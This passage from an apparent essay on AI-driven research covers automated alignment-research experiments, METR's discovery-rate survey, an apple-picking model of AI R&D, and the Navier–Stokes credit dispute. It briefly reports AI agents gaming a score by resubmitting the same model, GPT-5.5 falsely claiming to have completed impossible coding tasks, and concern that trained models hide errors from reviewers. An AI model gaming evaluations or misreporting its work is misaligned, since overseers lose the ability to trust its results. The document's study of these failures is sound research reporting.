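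A casual prompt might work on alignment because models have been trained on more of the published research than any one person has read, and they can propose ideas with very little compute. Several famous problems in mathematics needed only a combination of known tools that nobody had tried, and some alignment problems may be similar. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that automated researchers could do "a huge amount of work" on experiments, for example by testing ways to detect an AI that hides its real aims. If experiments are quick and inexpensive to run, models may not need good judgement about which ideas are promising, because they can try hundreds and keep the ones that work.

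Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weak AI model to train a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovers:

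(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student reaches 75 per cent when perfect training would get it to 80 per cent, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents spent far more hours than the researchers did, but an hour of a person's work is also far more expensive.

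The researchers deliberately gave the agents vague instructions. For example, they told one agent to consider tools for looking inside models and another to think about giving some training examples more weight. Different starting points helped, because agents without them soon settled on similar ideas, but even those agents scored almost three times as high as the people. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, the results became much worse. As in mathematics, a capable model seems to do better when the user says what to achieve and leaves the method open.

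But the methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics questions and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they used the method badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

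A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. The agents' score for each behaviour combined three to five tests and fell to zero if any one of them didn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by training a model for a single test. The agents reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvement carried over to a test they had never seen.

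Chen and colleagues also compared runs with and without expert ideas. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on these problems, started 30 runs from those ideas, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well. This is some of the best evidence outside mathematics that an expert's hint may add little, though all the agents had read the same survey of human research before they began. The agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas, but the comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people had up to eight hours and could not see a result and revise.

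These agents had more help than a person who types "solve alignment" into a chatbot. Researchers had already decided what counted as deception, found several tests for it, hidden one of them, and set other models to watch for cheating. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The researchers had put the expertise missing from the prompt into the tests, much as Thomas Bloom had put his into wording the Erdős problems carefully.

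In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early, partly trained version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the figure is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

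### Why a good score doesn't settle the whole problem

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging", even though researchers can measure common failures. A failure is like a counterexample, since one lie is enough to show that a model can deceive people. Showing that it never will is more like proving a theorem, because even a thousand honest answers aren't enough.

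Developers cannot settle whether a very capable AI would cause serious harm by giving it the power to do so and seeing what happens. They study weaker models and artificial situations, then judge how far the results apply. Bowkis and colleagues consider that judgement a dangerous kind of fuzzy task. People might discover a mistake in it only after they had released the system, whereas in most sciences later experiments would correct it.

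Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI could make such mistakes harder to catch even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of trials. Somebody can check a claim like that by running the program, but there is no equivalent test for a proposed solution to alignment.

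More papers may not help much, for the same reason that a second review by a copy of the same model adds little. Suppose ten studies all suggest a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 20 per cent. Ten papers from the same AI could easily be closer to the second case.

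Wen and colleagues hope that agents working on measurable problems can find a way for weak supervisors to train strong models reliably, which people could then use to train AI on the fuzzier parts of alignment. Bowkis and colleagues reply that somebody would still need to know whether the training had carried over, and nobody can measure that directly without a way to judge the fuzzy work. The method might still carry over, but a high score on measurable problems is not enough to show that it does.

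Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes running experiments, which AI is becoming good at, from conceptual work, which includes deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. Conceptual work has no reliable signal of progress. He thinks anyone who could automate it well would be close to solving the whole problem. He also warns that people may become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment, in which case pushing a model towards the best available score could make it worse.

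A casual user would find such work especially hard to judge. Carlsmith doubts that ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI help. A new theory of alignment might be just as hard for them to assess, and experts would not agree on the answer either.

In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let AI models edit the documents that set out their own guiding principles, which may be the most literal attempt to solve alignment by asking. Every model added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people more carefully, and to put users and society ahead of the company that made it. Naam found this encouraging, and the rules could be good, but a model that had only learned what people like to read would probably have written much the same rules.

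## Do such successes show that research is speeding up?

Research has sped up in some fields, but a handful of surprising solutions is poor evidence of that, and counts of discoveries are better. By August 2026, people were finding software flaws several times faster than in 2025. Mathematics had sped up only somewhat, and optimisation, the search for faster or cheaper methods, had not clearly sped up. Results from that autumn greatly strengthened the evidence that mathematics had sped up.

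### Three explanations of a surprising solution

Suppose a model solves a problem that has been open for 50 years. The model may be able to do something that no earlier model could, in which case solutions to harder problems should soon follow. Or perhaps earlier models could have solved it too, but nobody had tried them on it. Then there will be a burst of solutions that ends once people have worked through the backlog. Or a company may have tried thousands of problems, and this one happened to be easy. In that case, the number of solutions depends mostly on how much people spend on trying.

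To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to choose the problems in advance, give old and new models the same prompt and budget, run each model several times and report every failure. If only the new model succeeds, and does so repeatedly, the ability is new. If the old model does about as well, the ability was already there. If both succeed only rarely, the solutions probably come from making many attempts. This procedure goes further than Erik Hoel's demand that companies test their older models too.

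An old model's failure on a problem that a new one has just solved does not by itself show that the new model is better. Suppose two equally good models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. The new one solves about five. The old one has a 77 per cent chance of solving none of those five (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77), which would make the new model look far better. Running the new model again on the same five would expose the mistake, because it would usually fail too.

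The answer can be mixed, as a recent result in computer science shows. An unreleased Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several standard problems, such as finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. One of the two researchers who rewrote its proof for human readers had tried the same approach with a student years earlier and still had the student's notes from 2023. The researcher gave the notes and two published papers to two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both completed the crucial step in under half an hour, but neither managed it in three tries without the notes.

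These two models could evidently do the work once somebody supplied the approach, but they didn't find it themselves. The researcher, who already knew the answer, also gave them a hint by choosing the right papers. The internal model may have had a new ability or may have searched for longer. Adamczewski and Bloom's trials on Erdős conjectures come closer to testing this properly. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any, and in repeated attempts it solved two of them every time, so at least some of its ability was probably new.

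### The apple-picking model

Even a new ability may produce only a short burst of discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. A robot, representing AI agents working alone, picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person can reach every apple but works slowly. A taller robot represents a better model.

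Let λ be the share of apples within the agents' reach. Let x_H and x_A be the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which that spending finds apples nobody has picked. The share of apples left on the tree is then:

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term represents the low apples, which both humans and agents pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only humans can pick. The exponentials come from assuming that each extra dollar yields a fixed fraction of the apples still within reach. In this model, people and agents search at random, and neither helps the other work faster.

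In a made-up example, there are 1,000 open problems, and agents can reach 300 of them. Spending is in millions of dollars, r_A is 2, and r_H is 0.1.

| Total spending | Solved by agents alone | Solved by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 259 | 95 |
| $2 million | 295 | 181 |
| $3 million | 299 | 259 |
| $4 million | 300 | 330 |
| $10 million | 300 | 632 |

The agents' first million dollars solves 259 problems, the second 35 and the third only five. People overtake them during the fourth million. The best plan is to spend on agents until an extra dollar would do as much good if it went to people, which happens when spending on agents reaches:

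(1/r_A) ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

Here, that amount is about $1.05 million. At that point, agents have left about 37 of the easier problems unsolved, and further spending on either agents or people would solve them at a rate of about 74 per million dollars.

Now suppose that agents have solved all 300 problems, and a better model can solve 400. Spending a million dollars on the new model solves 86 more problems, and spending a second million solves only another 12. Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm about as much as a professional could in a week, or perhaps a month. But running an agent twice does not produce twice as much progress.

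### A one-time gain or a lasting rise

The usual economic models of AI research predict that research will speed up and stay faster, because they assume that AI either makes human researchers more productive or replaces them with computer researchers.

A one-time gain and a lasting speedup are easy to confuse at first. Suppose a field normally solves 50 problems a year. If a new model solves an extra 300 at once and the field then continues at 50 a year, the total after one year is 350. If AI instead permanently doubles the rate, the total is only 100. Both totals reach 600 after six years, and after ten the doubled rate is ahead, with 1,000 problems solved compared with 800.

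A series of one-time gains can also look like a lasting rise if new models arrive every few months. Terence Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. In his comparison, the machines had already reached the tops of the lowest walls in a mountain range, and he expected that "a few more will be breached" with the next big advance in the models.

Improving how developers train models makes the next model better, while solving a problem in number theory doesn't. Cunningham and Shetty therefore add a version in which the robot eats the apples and grows. Its growth sustains itself if f(λ)β is greater than 1, where f(λ) measures how densely apples hang at the robot's current height and β is how much it grows for each share of the apples it eats. If one extra unit of height leads to another 0.5 units, later gains are 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total, including the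 first unit, never passes 2. If it leads to another 1.2 units, the next gain is 1.44, and the gains keep growing until apples become scarcer. Cunningham and Shetty call this version only a proof of concept.

In spring 2026, the evidence suggested that agents were mostly finding easy improvements. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, Muon, a method invented by humans, cut the time by 21 per cent, while two improvements from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each. Separately, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar training program over two days. The agent kept about 20, which together gave an improvement of about 11 per cent.

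The apple-picking model leaves out some ways that AI could speed up research for longer. Agents can help people work faster, and a human discovery can open up new problems for agents. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled what its individual researchers could do. But AI research also needs scarce computing power for experiments, which more thinking cannot replace.

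### METR's survey of discovery rates

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR gathered all the public records of discoveries they could find and checked whether the pace of discovery changed around January. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the work but expect some mistakes remain.

Software showed by far the clearest change. The last column of this table roughly extends each 2026 count to a full year.

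| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Marked as found with AI | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts data | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 | 2.5 times |

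Flaws marked as found with AI make up most of the increase in cURL and OpenSSL but only a small share of the increase in Firefox and Microsoft's products. The rest may have been found by people who used AI without saying so, or who looked harder because they were worried. The new flaws may also matter less on average. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of known flaws rose by 45 per cent from one half-year to the next, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come months or years after a flaw is discovered.

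Progress in mathematics was harder to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers in July, about twice the monthly average for 2025, but a paper does not necessarily report a discovery. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that the number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, while the output of other fields had risen only a little on average.

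Lists of open problems are a better measure because mathematicians drew them up before AI could solve anything on them. Cunningham and Rush found that in 2026 AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro solved another, from a list of 100 by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green. The third is also on Green's list, and OpenAI's Astra solved half of it.

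But these numbers are small. Mathematicians solved 13 of Green's problems from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. People and AI settled three in 2026 by mid-August, counting the half-solved one as solved. If solutions arrive at random at the old rate, a period of seven and a half months would have three or more about one time in nine. The Erdős list contains far more solutions, but their dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons that Cunningham and Rush could not explain.

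They found no clear acceleration in seven measures of optimisation. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, was still improving by about 50 rating points a year. This puzzled them, since researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. AI companies may be keeping such discoveries secret, or people may have spent much more on searching for software flaws.

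Cunningham and Rush also collected statements from developers who said their systems needed no expert guidance. One was Hiverge, whose AI set a record for training an image classifier. But Cunningham and Rush warn that a generic prompt can hide expert work. If experts still have to choose the problems and check the answers, their time limits how fast research can go, however short the prompts become.

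### What the autumn results change

The survey soon went out of date. One of its seven measures of optimisation was the exponent of matrix multiplication, on which AI had made no progress by August. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for which doubling n multiplies the work by only seven.

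The exponent, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Strassen's method lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 the bound was about 2.371, and at that exponent doubling n multiplies the work by about 5.2. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. It cannot be lower, because the answer alone has n² entries.

OpenAI reported a bound of 2.258 in late September and 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the second proof as a 13-page argument that establishes the bound without giving a usable method. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit method that approaches the same exponent.

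On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. The proof works by contradiction, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some method beat 9/4, repeated use of it would shrink the networks that test whether all the items in a list are different until they were smaller than a separately proved limit allows. The proof also gives a lower bound for matrices of every size. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes at least about 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, compared with a billion multiplications in the schoolbook method. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two separate checking programs accepted an independent rebuild of the Lean proof.

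The drop from 2.371 to 2.25 is about 50 times as large as all the progress from 2010 to 2024. No further drop is possible because 2.25 is the exact answer, so the sharpest acceleration in any of the survey's optimisation measures is a one-time gain. It also won't make computers faster in practice, since the new methods don't beat existing ones at any realistic size.

*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November proof, which set a limit on networks that compare list items, also settled a question about circuits made of simple logic gates that had been open since the 1970s. Nobody had asked the model for this result, and OpenAI did not notice it until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. Go Check Yourself has since used Lean to check the step from the networks in the proof to ordinary circuits. Counts of discoveries will leave out such results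 until somebody notices them in the proofs.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in his field. The same evening, OpenAI also settled how many steps a Fourier transform needs in a standard model of computing. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that AI would bring "a whole new continent of mathematical truth" and no longer just isolated solutions. He had almost forgotten another researcher's AI-assisted proof from that month, which he would have ranked among the best of 2025 in its field.

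Aaronson was reacting to successes that AI companies chose to publish, so the usual selection effects apply. They are weaker here, because these questions were central to the field for decades before any model tried them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven Millennium Prize problems also suggests that research is speeding up. People had solved one in the 26 years before the survey. OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Adding up such lists can count the same problem more than once, since the Riemann hypothesis is on three of the five that Cunningham and Rush used.

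None of this refutes the apple-picking model. It defines a low apple as one the robot can reach, so any success can be explained by saying that the robot has grown. But it also predicts that a given AI model will soon run out of problems it can solve, and Astra's 172 failed attempts at 56 Erdős conjectures fit that prediction. The autumn results suggest that each new AI model reaches much further than the last, and that the lulls in new solutions between models may be too short to notice.

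### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts offer another way to judge the pace. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

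Todd included his own mistaken forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off. Their median estimate for when AI would do so was about 2054.

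An event with a 7 per cent chance happens about one time in 14, so that miss alone would not prove Todd's judgement was bad. But anyone who had said 50 per cent gave the event about seven times the probability he did, so the miss favours their forecast over his. Todd gives three reasons for the error. It was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, and his forecasts often fell between the two possibilities. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can be as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, which makes early progress look deceptively slow. He had also expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas.

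These forecasts show how much AI's abilities have surprised people, not how fast research is moving. A model can go from 32 to 94 per cent on FrontierMath without discovering anything, because somebody already knows every answer. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Some predictions about mathematics were much too optimistic. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected AI to solve about 99 per cent of current questions by the end of the year, but in October OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6 per cent of the problems it tried.

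### What a casual success adds

A confirmed solution from a casual prompt puts a lower limit on a model's ability. The proof produced from Price's generic request showed that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve that problem at least once without an expert's advice. The same proof from an expert's prompt would show less about the model, because some of the ideas might have come from the expert. A failed casual prompt does not show that a problem is beyond the model, since the model might solve it with a hint or more time.

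One success also gives little evidence of how reliable the model is. Research speeds up much more if the model succeeds every time than if it succeeds once in a thousand tries, because nobody has to sort through 999 wrong answers.

Two lower limits on what models can solve do not give a rate of progress either. Suppose casual users show in January that models can solve at least ten problems on a list, and in July that they can solve at least 30. The models' ability may have tripled, or the January models may have been able to solve all 30 but nobody had asked them to. To find out, someone would have to save the January requests, give them unchanged to each new model with web search turned off, and record the failures as carefully as the successes. The test would also have to use only problems whose solutions were still unpublished when developers trained the newer models.

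## What would it change about how research is done?

Casual prompts have already changed who contributes to mathematics and how much work people have to check. Some mathematicians have also begun to keep unfinished ideas to themselves. It is less certain that AI will use up the good problems, or that the world will need more mathematicians to explain what AI finds.

### Who can take part

Liam Price, an amateur, made a real contribution with a model that anyone could pay to use. But companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while, and running them on the hardest problems is expensive. The Next Web reports that OpenAI said its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations cost millions of dollars.

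Amateurs also need people to check their answers. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) warns that too few people have the skills to check all the proofs AI is producing. Price had a friend who knew whom to ask, but someone without one may struggle even to post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers share work before peer review. Since January, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Before that, according to Gault (2026), an academic email address was enough.

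The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a report on AI in October. Its summary, which Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, lists independent checking and access to AI among the priorities for mathematicians.

Easier access to answers may also discourage people from learning the subject. Gireeja Ranade, who teaches at Berkeley, had a student who no longer wanted to make an effort "now that all the models can do everything with just a prompt". Another came to her office the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked to talk about it as a kind of therapy. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) worries about whether enough students will be motivated to train for research, and whether there will be jobs for them. A few conversations can't show a trend, and the admissions figures are hard to interpret.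 PhD admissions at top American universities are down 15 per cent this autumn, but Roytburg reports this alongside deep cuts in federal research funding, so AI may have little to do with it.

### Where the work goes

The Academy expects AI to do more of the technical work, while people choose the questions, supply key ideas, and check and explain the results. People are already doing more checking.

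In September 2016 arXiv received 9,869 submissions. Monthly submissions doubled over the next eight years, to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in only two years, to 40,363. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests for staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

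From 1 October, arXiv has therefore limited each submitter to two new papers a calendar month, with at most three active at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Authors may still use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough. The complaint is about "thin papers of narrow scope", dense AI-written papers, and single studies split into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors take up much of the moderators' time with poor papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

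The limit did not stop submissions from growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4 per cent more than in September, compared with an average monthly rise of just under 3 per cent over the previous two years. But one month is too short to judge the policy, and the total does not show whether the papers got better. Many authors never sent more than two papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns.

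This rule should hardly affect an amateur with one good proof, but someone who submits every promising answer from a chatbot will soon reach the limit. At two papers a month, including rejected ones, one person would need more than 15 years to submit the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, not on how much science people are doing. She is right that the limit will delay some good work, but without more people or better tools to check papers, a higher limit would mostly make the queue longer.

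Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, expects explanation to need far more people than it does now. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), he imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year trying to understand one set of ideas from an AI system. His example is an AI that designs a huge fusion power plant using principles nobody has thought of. A proof that the design is safe would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant, so people would still have to judge whether the model matched reality.

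Sahai argues that even if AI makes each mathematician more productive, we won't need fewer of them, because people need time to understand something deeply, however good their tools are. Even if he is right, somebody has to pay for that time, and universities usually reward people for proving new theorems. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants universities to reward explanation as well. His *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes that a new and convincing "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a proof of an open problem has earned in the past.

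### Could the good problems run out?

Terence Tao (2026) argues that AI is using up good open problems faster than people can replace them. He compares the shortage to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by sea, since there are infinitely many possible problems but good ones are scarce. For example, anyone can ask for a digit of pi too far along for any computer to reach, but the answer would probably teach nobody anything. A good problem is hard enough to require a new idea, but close enough to known methods that people can learn from trying to solve it.

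AI also makes promising problems harder to recognise. If a model can solve both the easy and the fairly hard questions in a field, researchers can no longer judge from its success which ones were worth their time. They also don't know the limits of the models' abilities, partly because companies seldom publish failures. Tao therefore considers a promising problem the "scarce and precious resource" in mathematics. Researchers now have a reason to keep quiet about such problems, because he says even a rumour that somebody is working on one can set off a huge AI effort that solves it before the original project has had time to develop.

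Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, reports in *Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026) that colleagues have told him they will stop posting on arXiv. He has seen trainees rush papers online because they feared that others would quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work, and he now tells his own students to be careful about what they share. In the past, an outline of a proof was fairly safe to share because finishing it took so much effort. These are one person's observations from a few weeks in September, but they are what we would expect if Tao's argument is right.

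Auffinger thinks mathematicians could change these incentives, as biologists did during the Human Genome Project, when they agreed to release DNA sequences quickly. A later agreement was meant to ensure that the people who produced the data also got recognition. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, describes a new public list of open problems in applied mathematics, where people can also share proposed solutions. The list makes problems easier for both students and AI companies to find, so it will also test whether openness can last.

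Others doubt there will be a shortage at all. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Those games have fixed rules and a fixed aim, whereas mathematicians can choose new questions. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of a lecture Bernhard Riemann wrote in the 1850s, proposing a new way to think about curved spaces that Einstein used decades later in his theory of gravity. Avigad argues that no training system could have rewarded a model for choosing that direction, because the benefits took too long to appear.

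Avigad also wrote that AI had so far solved problems by combining known techniques, leaving the harder problems to people. Two weeks earlier, Sahai had written that the systems he worked with were already producing "beautiful new ideas". James Maynard said that Claude's August theorem seemed to contain a real new idea, which supports Sahai's view.

The apple-picking model leaves out the new problems that solutions can suggest. Suppose a field has 1,000 good problems and each solution suggests, on average, half a new one. People and AI can then solve 2,000 in total before running out (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on). If the average is 0.9, the total is 10,000, and if it is at least one, the problems never run out.

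Nobody has measured how many new problems each solution leads to, and the number probably depends on who reads the solutions. Jared Duker Lichtman and Tao understood the proof that Price obtained, so they saw other uses for it. In July, Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that when people tried to get machines to ask questions, the results were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". If that is still true, an AI proof that nobody understands will solve one problem and lead to few new ones.

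### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The events behind Tao's warning about rumours took place in early September. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. No real fluid can do this, so in a blowup the equations would stop describing reality.

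The equations include a term for an outside force, such as a spoon stirring a cup of tea. Most experts leave it out, assuming it doesn't affect whether a blowup can happen. Howlett explains in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to use this term to cause a blowup. But their forces were rough, and the official problem requires a smooth one.

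Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge took up this approach about a year ago, with help from several AI models. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster says the project was personal. On 15 August they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They announced it on 7 September. OpenAI announced a blowup for the full Navier–Stokes equations 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

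In OpenAI's account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had just begun training an unusually strong model, so they set it to work on all the unsolved ones. After it produced a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, they moved most of their agents to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. It used about 130 billion tokens on the problem, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude used in Jarred Sumner's sessions.

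Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else was trying to use a smooth force, and he did not think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He says OpenAI's staff first told him the model had received only the problem statement. During the same call, he learned that a whole team had worked on it, that it had tried easier problems first, and that the work had begun after news of his progress reached the company. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When he asked whether the company had trained the model on those sessions, he got no answer. He has said he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

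OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. At a press briefing reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." In its written account, the company says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it calls this unlikely.

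The company also says that it gave separate groups of agents every version of the problem, including the ones with a force. That would explain why the agents tried this approach without a tip about the method. But both sides agree that the effort began with a rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes. The rumour was false, but it gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on the attempt. Xiao Ma had given ChatGPT a similar hint by telling it that a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture existed.

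They also disagree about how OpenAI offered to share the credit. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster says he received two proposals. Under one, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would follow the next day. Under the other, he alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge OpenAI's model, leaving out Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. He declined both. OpenAI has since recognised that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, and does not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

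Howlett's article repeated an allegation that OpenAI had completed the proof with a single prompt. But OpenAI says its researchers regrouped the agents, gave them the Euler solution and passed the best ideas from one group to another. The proof is therefore a poor example of what a casual prompt can do.

Buckmaster gives Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa credit for the basic idea and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. A list of the first people or machines to finish each proof would leave both of them out.

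### Did OpenAI solve the problem through a loophole?

The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. In two of them, a fluid with no outside force always behaves smoothly. In the other two, a blowup is possible when a smooth force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI proved both of these. Many experts had been thinking about a fluid with no force, and the proof does not establish whether such a fluid can blow up.

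The force in OpenAI's proof stays smooth while the fluid's speed grows without limit, and the fluid's total energy stays finite, so the result doesn't come from simply applying an infinite force. The fluid forms a shrinking, stretching whirlpool in which several large effects have to cancel almost exactly. The Clay Mathematics Institute allowed a force when it set the problem in 2000, so OpenAI solved the official problem, but not the version that many specialists most wanted to understand.

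This case differs from the trivial counterexamples in OpenConjecture, where a model exploited careless wording. Here the wording was deliberate, and even the version with a force was extremely hard. A casual user who asked about "the Navier–Stokes problem" would still need an expert to explain which version the answer had settled.

### Who should get the credit?

Mathematicians had already proposed rules for such cases. About 60 people discussed AI and mathematics at a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a smaller group then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). The group published it in June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

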